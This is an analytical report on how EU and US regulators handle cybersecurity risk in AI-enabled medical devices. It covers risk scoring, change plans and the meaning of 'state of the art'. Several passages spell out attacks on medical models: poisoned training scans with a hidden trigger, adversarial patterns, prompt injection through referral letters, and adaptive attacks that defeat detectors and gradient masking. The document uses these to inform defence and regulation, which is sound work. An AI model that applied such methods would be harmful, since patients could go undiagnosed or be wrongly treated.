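CR515 describes 15 types of threat at different stages of a model's life. It covers poisoning, adversarial examples and attempts to extract training data, as the FDA's draft does. It also names two threats that have no entry of their own in the draft's list:

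- In an output integrity attack, someone changes the model's prediction after the model has produced it. The X-ray reading aid might correctly find a tumour, for instance, while the clinician's screen shows a healthy lung.
- In an AI supply chain attack, someone tampers with a machine learning library or another component from an outside supplier.

According to Hogan Lovells, CR515 also ties the risk assessment to effects on patient safety and suggests protective measures for each stage. It supplements SW96, an AAMI standard on security risk management, so a manufacturer that already uses SW96 wouldn't need a separate process for its model.

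### Approving model updates in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before it significantly changes a device. This is awkward for developers of trained models, who often want to improve the models with new data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain future changes together with the original device.

In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop, test and introduce them. It also assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. It may need a new submission for a change outside the plan, such as extending a chest X-ray model to children.

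The first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A month later, in draft guidance on AI, it encouraged manufacturers to consider including a plan, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025).

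A plan could make a device more secure against attacks. If researchers published a new way to fool X-ray classifiers, a manufacturer whose plan already covers retraining against manipulated images could respond within weeks, without waiting for a new review. In the EU, the same retraining could end an older device's exemption from the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

But each planned update also gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data. Suppose the manufacturer retrains its model every three months on images from client hospitals, and someone at one hospital adds images of diseased lungs that carry a small mark and are labeled "healthy". The updated model could pass every accuracy test in the plan and still miss disease whenever the mark appears. The FDA would not normally review that update before it was used on patients.

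These plans are still worth having, but they should include security safeguards. The manufacturer could check the origin of each new batch of data, compare the new model's answers with the old one's, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong. The FDA can examine these safeguards when it reviews the plan. If the manufacturer promises only that accuracy won't fall, reviewers have little reason to believe that the updates will be secure.

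### Generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use the technology behind chatbots. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legislation.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) poses 26 questions, grouped into risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, files on foundation models, and AI agents. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies build on. Cybersecurity is not a separate category, though several of the topics matter for it.

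The FDA has traditionally relied on testing software with a representative sample of inputs. In a passage quoted by RAPS, the FDA writes that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this to be practical. The same reasoning applies to attacks on the image classifiers that the FDA already authorises, since nobody can test every possible image.

The paper's proposed risk framework also considers how independently a device acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale that runs from giving information, through directing a person's action, to acting with full autonomy. Greater autonomy can make an attack harder to stop. A clinician may notice a false summary caused by a hidden instruction before anyone acts on it, but if the same instruction reaches a model that adjusts treatment by itself, nobody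 may have the chance to step in.

Foundation models pose a different problem, because a device manufacturer may know little about how its supplier trained the model and may not control when the supplier changes it. The paper discusses voluntary master files, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the manufacturer. This could let reviewers ask the supplier about poisoned training data when the manufacturer doesn't have the answers. It would only work if suppliers took part, and a company selling a general-purpose model to millions of customers may see little reason to do so for a few medical ones.

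Arnold & Porter also lists AI agents and their use of external tools among the paper's subjects. If an agent can read referral letters and place orders, a prompt injection in a letter could cause it to issue a prescription or cancel a test. External limits on what the agent may do, like those Doctronic's co-CEO described for its prescription-renewal pilot, would reduce the damage.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, but Covington cautions that formal guidance may still be several steps away. A manufacturer that wanted to sell the first generative AI device before formal guidance is issued would have to rely largely on the general cybersecurity guidance and the 2025 draft. The draft's list of threats does not include prompt injection, but the FDA presents the list as examples, so a reviewer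 could still ask how the device handles hidden instructions.

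## Can risk analysis built for accidents account for an attacker?

Manufacturers in the EU and the US assess risk with the same international standard, ISO 14971, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Because an attacker decides whether the harm happens, security assessments usually keep the severity but replace the probability with exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use a weakness.

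### How ISO 14971 estimates risk

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines risk in the same way as the MDR. ISO confirmed this edition in March 2025, so it is still current. The manufacturer of an X-ray reading aid would work through these steps:

1. Identify the hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong result on the clinician's screen.
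2. Estimate each risk by giving one value to the probability of the harm and another to its severity. A tumour that goes untreated would rank near the top for severity.
3. Compare the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk. The manufacturer has to set these criteria itself, because the standard contains no acceptable levels.
4. Reduce any risk that is too high, then assess what remains.
5. Keep checking after the device goes on sale whether the measures work.

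The standard doesn't exclude attackers. Its scope includes risks related to "data and systems security", and its definition of foreseeable misuse includes a note that misuse can be intentional. Attacks are difficult to handle in step 2, where the manufacturer needs a probability.

Estimating the probability of harm was already difficult for software before anyone worried about attackers. Engineers can measure how quickly a metal part wears out, but a programming error is either there or not. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* therefore advises manufacturers to concentrate on finding errors that could be dangerous, and to judge most of them by severity alone. The standard IEC 62304 tells manufacturers to assume that software will fail, with a probability of 1. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that this applies only when they sort software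 into safety classes, and that they can use more realistic figures elsewhere. ISO (2020), a companion guide to ISO 14971, has a section on risks whose probability nobody can estimate and an annex on security. Safety engineers are therefore used to working without a reliable probability, but mostly for errors that nobody is trying to trigger.

### One scan in a million

Suppose the reading aid misses tumours whenever a certain faint pattern appears in a scan, and the pattern occurs by chance in one scan per million. A hospital that reads 200 scans a day would see the pattern about once every 14 years. Many manufacturers would accept that risk.

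Now suppose an attacker can alter the stored images and adds the pattern to a share *a* of them. The failure rate becomes:

(1 − a) × 1/1,000,000 + a

| Share of scans the attacker alters | Failure rate | At 200 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in about 14 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | Once in about 50 days |
| All | Every scan | 200 times a day |

Even an attacker who alters very few scans makes the original figure almost irrelevant. If the manufacturer improved the model so that the pattern occurred by chance in only one scan per ten million, the first row would change to about 137 years, but the other two would hardly change.

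The manufacturer can estimate the one-in-a-million figure by running the model on enough ordinary scans. It can't estimate *a* this way, because *a* depends on who wants to harm the hospital's patients and what other options they have, and isn't a property of the device. *a* can also rise from zero overnight if somebody publishes a tool for adding the pattern. And an attacker can choose which patients to harm, whereas chance failures are spread across everyone who has a scan.

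In a similar example from the FDA's 2026 guidance, a clinician encounters an unknown software anomaly during normal use. It appears only sporadically, so the manufacturer judges the risk acceptable. An attacker might look for such an anomaly and find a way to trigger it continuously, and the risk may then no longer be acceptable. The trade magazine Quality Digest describes a race condition, an error that depends on which of two operations finishes first. It occurs by accident once in 10,000 runs, but an attacker might be able to trigger it at will. The accident and the attack pose the same danger to the patient, so the magazine advises manufacturers to analyse both and score them differently.

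The probability of deliberate acts can sometimes be estimated from past cases. Insurers can price burglary, even though each burglar makes a choice, because there are many burglaries and the total changes slowly. A similar approach might work for ransomware in hospitals, which is common enough to count. There is no such record of attacks on medical AI models in clinical use, so a manufacturer that relied on past cases would enter a probability of zero.

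### Exploitability in place of probability

The FDA gives two reasons for keeping security and safety risk management separate. First, the possible harms may differ, because a security assessment can include indirect harm to patients, as well as business risks that the agency doesn't review. Second, the factors assessed may differ. Because security failures can be intentional, the FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. This is probably a bit too strong for common attacks, but it is fair for attacks on AI models.

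The manufacturer assesses exploitability instead. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets it either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder rating that holds for the device's whole life. The milder rating is hard to justify because weaknesses tend to become easier to exploit over time. The FDA also wants manufacturers to design out any vulnerability in the US government's catalogue of known exploited ones.

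Two AAMI documents describe how to run a security risk management process alongside the safety process in ISO 14971. TIR57 sets out principles and explains how the two processes should connect. SW96 contains specific requirements and applies ISO 14971's framework to security risks throughout a device's life. The FDA recommends that manufacturers write the kind of security risk management plan and report that these documents describe.

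The security and safety teams need to share their work with each other. If the security team finds that an intruder could change an insulin dose, it needs to tell the safety team, which may have assumed that only a programming error could do this. If the security team then adds a password, the safety team has to check that a nurse can still stop the pump in an emergency. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain in their submissions how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

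According to Blue Goat Cyber, the manufacturer combines an exploitability rating with the severity scale from ISO 14971 in a table called a risk matrix. A very severe harm can therefore receive a lower overall rating if the attack is hard to carry out.

### Scoring one weakness

Analysts usually rate a weakness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an open standard that gives a score from 0 to 10. It was designed for office computers and servers, so it doesn't cover effects on patients. Coley and Chase (2019), working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, adapted it for the FDA in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*. They kept the version 3.0 scoring system and added questions that help analysts choose the right value for each part of the score.

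Suppose the reading aid keeps its own copies of scans, and anyone on the hospital network can replace a copy without logging in. They can't read the scans, and the originals remain available in the hospital's archive. This is the weakness that would let an attacker add the one-in-a-million pattern to every scan. An analyst would score it like this:

| Part of the score | Question | Answer | Value |
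|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Can the attacker use a network? | Yes, an ordinary internet-type network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Can the attacker try at will? | Yes, so complexity is low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Must the attacker have an account? | No | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must somebody else do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the attack reach a component under separate control? | No | Selects the formula below |
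| Confidentiality | Can the attacker read sensitive data? | No | 0 |
| Integrity | Can the attacker change diagnostic data? | Yes, the scans themselves | 0.56 |
| Availability | Can the attacker block access to data? | No | 0 |

The first four values give the exploitability part of the score, and the last three give the impact:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60

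The sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, a "high" severity. The calculation includes neither the one-in-a-million figure nor any estimate of how many people would want to attack the hospital.

Analysts can also use the score to compare protections. If attackers needed an ordinary user account, the score would fall to 6.5. If they had to intercept scans in transit, the attack complexity would be rated high and the score would be 5.9. Uncertainty raises the score, because Coley and Chase tell analysts to assume the worst when they don't know an answer. An analyst unsure whether intruders could read the scans would arrive at 9.1.

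The number alone doesn't distinguish a changed scan from a changed invoice. Because the attacker can change diagnostic data, the analyst also marks the weakness as a potential danger to patients, which may call for a separate safety analysis.

The FDA qualified the rubric in 2020 only for assessing weaknesses found after a device is on sale. The evidence for it is encouraging but limited. According to the FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*, MITRE tested the rubric with four manufacturers on seven real weaknesses and seven theoretical ones. A table lists six real weaknesses that the manufacturers rescored, three of which moved to a different severity band. One rose from 5.3 to 8 because the team had originally considered only what an outside researcher had reported, not the other damage the same flaw allowed. The participants thought the new scores were more accurate,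 but there was no independent measure of accuracy.

Scores also depend on who assigns them. The same document compares how two US government sources rated the same weaknesses in medical devices. Their ratings matched on all eight parts of the score in only about 37% of cases, and differed most on the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. With the rubric, separate teams at the same manufacturer gave much closer scores, though the FDA's table covers only three such comparisons.

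The FDA cautions that the data behind these scores are qualitative. The inputs are categories such as "low" and "high", although the decimal point makes a score look like a measurement. A weakness that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as dangerous.

### Do the scores fit attacks on models?

The missing login in the example is an ordinary software flaw, which the manufacturer can fix by adding one. An adversarial example can work without such a flaw, because the software may run exactly as its programmers intended while the model gives the wrong answer. Coley and Chase tell analysts to focus more on the underlying vulnerability than on the attack, but in an adversarial example that vulnerability is the way the model has learned to read images.

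An analyst can still answer the questions. Take a model that assesses photographs of moles, and an attacker who can fool it with a printed or digital pattern. If the other answers stay the same as in the table above, the score depends on how the pattern reaches the model:

| Route | Attack vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph sent over the internet | Network | 7.5 |
| Printed pattern on the skin beside the mole | Local | 6.2 |
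| Patch on the camera lens | Physical | 4.6 |

The ranking partly succeeds because it reflects the access an attacker needs, which matters a great deal for attacks on medical AI. But the middle row gets its score for the wrong reason. The analyst chooses "local" because the attacker uses no network and doesn't touch the device. In the rubric, however, "local" means that the attacker can log on to the system, and someone with a pattern on their skin has no login.

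The scores work less well for the model itself. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model so that altered photographs fool it six times out of ten instead of every time. This is an improvement, but the attack complexity is still rated low because an attacker can keep trying with little effort, so the score stays at 7.5. A manufacturer that cares mainly about its scores would have no reason to retrain the model.

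Keeping the design secret doesn't lower the score either, because analysts must assume that the attacker knows everything about how the device works. In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, attacks worked less well without access to the model. Analysts are probably right to ignore that difference for a device that will be in use for ten years, because someone may steal or copy the model in that time. But the score is then based on a stronger attacker than many hospitals will face.

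Data poisoning fits vulnerability scoring least well. The attacker may have done the damage before the device existed, so it is hard to say what "access to the device" would mean. Coley and Chase list the number of affected patients among the gaps in CVSS 3.0, and suggest recording whether a weakness affects one patient, a hospital or all hospitals. The number of patients affected could be the most important fact about the risk from a poisoned model, because every copy shares the defect.

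FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, has since published version 4.0, which can take human safety into account. This helps in rating the severity of an attack on a model, but there is still no code flaw to score. A sensible approach would be to use CVSS for the route into the device and assess the model separately, by recording what the attacker needs to know, how often the attack works and how many patients share the model. These records wouldn't give a single score, but a reviewer could use them to see whether retraining had made the model harder to fool.

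### How much precaution is enough?

If risk analysis ignores how likely an attack is, a manufacturer might seem to need a defence against every attack, including a foreign intelligence service bribing its engineers. Precautions cost money, and some can harm patients. SC Magazine's *FDA vulnerability grading system proves all risk not created equal* comes close to ignoring likelihood. It argues that the impact of hacking a pacemaker is unacceptable even if the probability is low, because the hacker can kill the patient. Taken literally, this would rule out every pacemaker with a wireless connection, since the FDA acknowledges that no device can be completely secure.

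Rating exploitability also helps limit which attacks a manufacturer must address first. An attack that requires a bribed engineer and a stolen signing key is much harder than one that requires a laptop on the hospital network, so it gets a lower rating, and the manufacturer can address it later or accept the risk. The manufacturer also decides in advance which risk ratings it will accept. In Blue Goat Cyber's example, low and medium risks can stay in the device with a written justification, while high and very high risks need more work. Setting the threshold before scoring makes it harder to play down a risk when the launch date is near.

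This answers the objection that precautions would be limitless, but it doesn't show that the limit is in the right place. Manufacturers set the limit themselves, and a company in a hurry can set a lenient one. Exploitability also doesn't account for motive. The same weakness could get the same rating for ease of attack in a head of state's pacemaker and in a little-used laboratory instrument, although far more people would be interested in attacking the pacemaker.

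Analysts can account for evidence of real attacks through an optional part of CVSS, where they record whether working attack code exists. Coley and Chase add a question about whether anyone is using that code. A known attack makes a weakness more urgent, but the absence of known attacks is less of a reason to leave a serious weakness alone. This seems right because successful attacks may go unnoticed.

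Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can accept a risk that meets its own criteria. The EU rules are stricter. As Casus Consulting summarises them, the manufacturer must reduce each risk "as far as possible" and show that the device's benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose the reading aid's weakness scores 5.9 and the manufacturer's criteria allow medium risks. In the EU, the manufacturer would still have to add a digital signature to each scan if that made tampering harder without harming patients. The MDR's wording doesn't mention cost as a reason to leave a risk in place.

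Likelihood also matters again when the manufacturer weighs benefit against risk. Suppose it could retrain its model to resist altered scans, but the new model would miss one more tumour in every 10,000 ordinary scans. At 200 scans a day, this is about seven extra missed tumours a year. Suppose also that an attack would cause 70 missed tumours before anyone noticed, and that retraining would prevent it completely. Retraining would then prevent more missed tumours than it caused only if the hospital could otherwise expect such an attack more often than about once every ten years.

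The manufacturer only has to argue whether attacks are likely to be more or less frequent than once in ten years, and a reviewer can challenge that argument. This doesn't require a precise probability, but an exploitability score can't settle the question because it doesn't include an estimate of how often anyone will attack. The manufacturer doesn't need to make this argument for the digital signature, because the signature doesn't reduce accuracy.

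## What does "state of the art" demand when attacks keep improving?

The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the "state of the art". In device regulation, the phrase means roughly what competent manufacturers already do, rather than the most advanced version of something, as it does in everyday use. This standard works fairly well for passwords and encryption, where specialists agree on good practice, but much less well for attacks on trained models, because attackers have broken most of the defences that researchers have proposed.

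### What the term means

Neither the MDR nor the AI Act defines the state of the art. *MDCG 2021-5 Rev. 1*, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on standards, collects definitions from other documents, none of which is legally binding. These documents include the "Blue Guide", the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, and MEDDEV 2.7/1, older guidance on clinical evaluation. The table lists their definitions alongside the two laws.

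| Document | How it uses or explains the term |
|---|---|
| MDR | Refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" without explaining it |
| AI Act, Article 8 | Uses the same phrase, applied to AI and related technologies |
| ISO 14971 | The stage that technical capability has reached at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience |
| MDCG 2020-6, on clinical evidence | Nearly the same, but adds accepted clinical practice and patient management |
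| MEDDEV 2.7/1 | Includes comparable devices and the other treatments available to patients |
| Blue Guide | Assumes that harmonised standards reflect it |

According to a note in ISO 14971, the state of the art is what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, not necessarily the most advanced solution. The maker of an insulin pump therefore doesn't have to use an encryption method published last month, but it can't use one that specialists abandoned years ago. The Johner Institute's *State of the art* contrasts the term with the "state of science". Product liability law has its own test, which refers to scientific and technical knowledge.

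It is less clear how strictly the term binds a manufacturer. The Medical Device Coordination Group stresses that "taking into account" the state of the art is different from complying with it. In *State of the Art in MDR IVDR*, slides from the Austrian firm QMD Services, Nistor (2022) takes the stricter view that any device on the market must count as state of the art. The MDR gives this view some support for software, because section 17.2 requires it to be developed "in accordance with" the state of the art. A manufacturer that considered good practice and then ignored it would have trouble meeting that requirement.

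US device law has no real equivalent of "state of the art"; the nearest is the FDA's list of recognised consensus standards. The agency can recognise all or part of a standard, and a manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms, which often reduces the supporting data it needs. Using these standards is generally voluntary, and the FDA can withdraw its recognition. The list already includes CR515, the AAMI report on threats to machine learning, while the European standard on AI cybersecurity was still a draft in mid-2026.

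### How standards fill the gap

Manufacturers and reviewers usually look for the state of the art in the latest standards. But the EU has harmonised few of the standards it wants for medical devices. By October 2024 it had harmonised 26 of the 277 it had requested under the MDR, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024). MedTech Europe reported that the total had reached 65 by July 2026, still less than a quarter of the 277.

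The European Commission's July 2026 draft, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would not add a cybersecurity standard either. Its additions include standards on condoms, washer-disinfectors and surgical lasers, but none on software.

A lawsuit caused part of the delay. ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, sued the Commission over the release of their standards. For more than a year the EU harmonised no standards based on theirs, according to Casus Consulting's *MDCG Standards Working Group Meeting* (2026). The EU resumed harmonising them in January 2026 under an interim agreement, with the case still pending.

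The most important standard here is IEC 81001-5-1, which covers the secure development and maintenance of health software. Published in December 2021 (IEC, 2021), it adapts the industrial security standard IEC 62443-4-1 to healthcare and sets out what a manufacturer should do at each stage of a product's life, such as analysing threats, testing security and handling reported flaws.

The EU has scheduled IEC 81001-5-1 for harmonisation on 27 May 2028, according to DQS's *IEC 81001-5-1*. Until it is harmonised, following it gives no presumption that a device meets the MDR. But the Commission said in 2019 that the latest editions of standards should be regarded as state of the art whether or not the EU has harmonised them. A manufacturer can still rely on the standard if its technical file explains how following it meets the legal requirements.

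Experts have begun drafting a second edition to replace the current 2021 text, according to ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security*, and the IEC guarantees the first edition's stability only until 2028. If the EU harmonises the 2021 text, manufacturers could gain a legal presumption of conformity from an edition whose replacement is already being drafted.

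A more basic limit of IEC 81001-5-1 is that it prescribes activities but sets no level of resistance a product must reach. The maker of an X-ray reading aid could carry out every activity and still sell a model that fails on every altered image. Newer documents come closer to addressing this problem. The June 2026 list from CENELEC (2026), one of the European standards bodies, includes guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. A separate standard on security risk management for manufacturers, ISO 81001-5-2, reached the committee draft stage in July 2026, according to ISS's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security*.

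### What notified bodies can ask for

The Medical Device Coordination Group states that a notified body can't require IEC 81001-5-1 or any other standard, even by appealing to the state of the art, because manufacturers must comply with the law, not with standards. An EU court confirmed in 2023 that a manufacturer may choose an equivalent alternative even to a harmonised standard. But the notified body must consider available standards, guidance and best practice when it assesses a device, whether or not the manufacturer claims to follow them. A manufacturer that doesn't follow a standard should expect to explain why its solution is as good.

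Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies, defends this arrangement in a letter on cybersecurity. It rejects the complaint that "state of the art" is a vague benchmark. It argues that the contest with attackers never ends, so detailed technical rules in legislation would be out of date before anyone could amend them. It wants a harmonised standard based on IEC 81001-5-1 instead.

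Attacks improve quickly, which is a good reason for the law not to name specific defences. A law that had named one defence for image classifiers in 2017 would probably have required manufacturers to install something that researchers broke within a year. But a flexible benchmark relies on assessors to judge which defences are adequate, and two notified bodies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, has also said that few cybersecurity experts are available for assessments, according to Citeline's *How Harmonized Standards Are The Answer To EU Notified Body Cybersecurity Work*.

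Team-NB also says that passive defence can't succeed against nation states, whose resources far exceed any company's, and that governments have to defend actively against them. This fits Ludvigsen's view that the MDR requires protection against all but the most sophisticated adversaries. Manufacturers still have to protect their devices against ordinary criminals, and many of the published attacks on medical models require far fewer resources than a state has.

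### The date that counts

Because the definition refers to "a given time", whether a device passes can depend on the date. EU product rules apply to each unit when the manufacturer first supplies it. Suppose a notified body certified a reading aid in 2024 and researchers broke its main defence in 2026. A copy the manufacturer sells in 2027 must meet the requirements as they apply that year, despite the 2024 certificate.

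The manufacturer can't simply wait for the certificate to expire either. Annex I of the EU regulation requires it to use information gathered after sale to re-evaluate hazards and risks, and to change its protective measures if necessary. It doesn't have to bring every installed device up to the latest practice. A scanner from 2018 may lawfully stay in use with older security, as long as the remaining risk is still acceptable.

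Certificate renewal is the main formal check. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), notified bodies should concentrate on experience since the device went on sale, updates to the risk analysis and changes to the device, including changes related to the evolving state of the art. They should not repeat the original assessment. The regulation applies from 25 February 2027, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*.

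Under these rules, manufacturers must list the changes they have made because of the state of the art, as Emergo by UL's *Europe Legislates More Formal Notified Body Processes and Timelines* explains. A company that changed nothing would have nothing to list, so the notified body would have to notice from the risk analysis that a defence no longer works, which is harder than reviewing a change the company has pointed out.

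The December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would replace fixed five-year renewals with periodic reviews that consider developments in the state of the art, according to Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*. That could improve security if the reviews are frequent, since attacks can improve a lot in five years.

Harmonised standards can also lag behind good practice. In a case about garden machinery, an EU court ruled that manufacturers keep the presumption of conformity from an old standard until the Commission explicitly withdraws it, even if a newer standard exists. The July 2026 draft would give manufacturers 18 months to move from the old versions of two standards on sterilisation and clinical studies. With a similar delay for a security standard, a device with a known weakness could still be presumed to conform.

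### Why defences against attacks on models keep failing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its main types are below, with medical examples added:

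| Type of attack | Medical example | Defences in use | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A pattern that hides a tumour from a reading aid | Adversarial training, mathematical guarantees | Lower accuracy, heavy computation, large changes such as patches |
| Poisoning | Mislabelled scans in the training data | Checks on data, training methods that limit outliers | A few well-made records may pass |
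| Privacy attack | Queries that reveal a patient's record | Differential privacy, limits on queries | Lower accuracy |
| Supply chain attack | A pretrained network with a hidden trigger | Signatures, trusted suppliers | A signed file can still contain the trigger |
| Direct prompting | A user who types instructions that override a chatbot's rules | Safety training, filters | New wording gets through |
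| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in a referral letter | Filters, limits on what the model may do | The model can't reliably tell text from instructions |

For several of these attacks, researchers have repeatedly announced a defence that worked in their own tests and then failed against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose a manufacturer adds a detector that gives each image a score D for how likely it is that someone has altered it. The attacker can add that score to the problem from the earlier account of adversarial examples, with a number c that sets how much weight it gets:

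maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The attacker's solution is an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detection methods with attacks of this general kind.

Other defences only hide the gradient that the attacker follows. A program might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before passing the image to the model. Most tiny changes then make no difference, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack fails. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then test whether the resulting image still fools the model after rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on hidden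 gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

Researchers then knew that they should test against adaptive attackers, but this proved hard to do well, and the people who build a defence may not be the best at breaking it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to run such tests.

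The same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised developers to limit the damage it can do.

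The medical results from 2026 don't change this picture much. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. The extra training in *Aloe-Vision* was more promising, but it hasn't yet been tested against an attack designed to get past it.

Even a defence that usually works may not be enough. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). That many failures might attract attention on a live hospital system, but an attacker with a copy of the device can make all the attempts in private.

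Adversarial training held up in the 2018 study, and NIST's taxonomy lists it among three defences against evasion that have proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an image, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no small change will alter the answer. All three have drawbacks and protect only partially. On a standard test with small everyday photographs, the best classifiers in 2024 got about 74% right under attack, compared with nearly 100% on unaltered images.

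### What must a manufacturer do without a settled defence?

A manufacturer could argue that the state of the art then requires very little. The definition refers to generally accepted good practice, and if specialists haven't accepted any defence for medical models, there is no practice to follow. Its competitors' models are just as easy to fool, and if it follows IEC 81001-5-1 and describes the remaining weakness honestly, it has done what everyone else does.

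This reading makes the benchmark easiest to meet where patients are least protected. It also gives manufacturers a collective reason not to improve, since a defence becomes accepted practice only once enough of them use it. And it overlooks a separate requirement in the MDR. Section 4 of Annex I says that protective measures must take account of the state of the art, but also that the remaining risk must be acceptable. A high risk does not become acceptable just because no good defence exists.

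The opposite reading starts from that second requirement. Section 4 puts safe design before protective measures and warnings, and the safest design may be to leave out a function that nobody can defend. MEDDEV 2.7/1 supports comparing the device with its alternatives, because it counts other treatments and devices as part of the state of the art. If a radiologist can read the scans without AI, the manufacturer has to explain why patients should accept the extra risk of attack.

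But this could do more harm than the attacks. Suppose the reading aid finds three tumours per 1,000 scans that radiologists would otherwise miss. At 200 scans a day, it would find about 219 extra tumours a year. If a successful attack hid 70 tumours before anyone noticed, as in the earlier example, a hospital would be better off without the aid only if it suffered more than three such attacks a year. That seems very unlikely, since no attack on a clinical model has been confirmed anywhere.

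The state of the art is better interpreted as applying to the whole device. There may be no settled way to make a classifier resist every altered image, but there are accepted ways to sign images, restrict access, record what happened and limit the effects of a wrong output. For example, a closed-loop insulin system can have a maximum dose set in ordinary software that the model can't override. A manufacturer that omits such a limit can't excuse the omission on the grounds that adversarial examples are an unsolved research problem. Manufacturers should also try the partial defences that have held up under serious testing, or show that these would reduce accuracy too much.

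On this interpretation, the manufacturer should sometimes leave out the AI function. The clearest case would be a model that takes input from strangers, acts without human review and has no independent limit on its output, such as an agent that reads incoming letters and changes prescriptions. There is much less reason to leave out an X-ray reading aid that gives a radiologist a second opinion. The proposed revision of the MDR is consistent with this interpretation, since Osborne Clarke expects it to require manufacturers to show state-of-the-art security practices suited to a device's use, its surroundings and the possible consequences of an incident.

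### Old devices and newly found flaws

Ordinary software flaws are easier to repair than weaknesses in a model, but AI is now helping people find far more of those flaws. For each one, the manufacturer has to write an update, test it and get it onto every device in use, and an attacker needs only one device that hasn't received it yet.

Hospitals often keep equipment for ten years or more. A scanner designed in 2018 around Windows 10 met accepted practice at the time, but Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025. The scanner may still produce excellent images, but its processor may be too slow for newer software, and replacing the operating system could mean testing the whole device again. People with AI tools can now search its old components for flaws much faster than anyone could when the notified body assessed it.

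Manufacturers can use the same tools to search their own code before release. Once most competent companies do this, a company that doesn't will have fallen behind the state of the art, even if its methods were good when it designed the device. Manufacturers could also have to supply updates faster. An annual update may have been reasonable when finding a flaw took a specialist several months, but it is much harder to justify if an attacker can find the same flaw in an afternoon.

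## What can verification and validation prove about an attack?

Manufacturers use verification and validation to show that a device works. Verification is evidence that the device meets its written specification, and validation is evidence that it meets the needs of its intended use. Specifications and intended uses do not normally describe an attacker, so a device can pass both checks and still fail on a manipulated scan. Other tests look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but most can prove only that a weakness exists, not that there is none.

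### What the standards ask for

ISO 13485, the quality management standard that is now part of US regulation, covers verification and validation in clause 7.3, on design and development. In verification (7.3.6), the manufacturer confirms that the finished design meets the requirements it started from. In validation (7.3.7), the manufacturer confirms that the product can meet the requirements for its "specified application or intended use". The FDA applies clause 7.3 to software-driven devices of every class.

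IEC 62304, the standard on developing and maintaining medical device software, describes how to verify software at each level, from single units to the whole system, but does not cover validation of the finished device. The MDR uses the terms "verification" and "validation" without defining them. Section 17.2 of Annex I lists them among the principles for developing software, and Annex II requires the technical documentation to summarise the test results.

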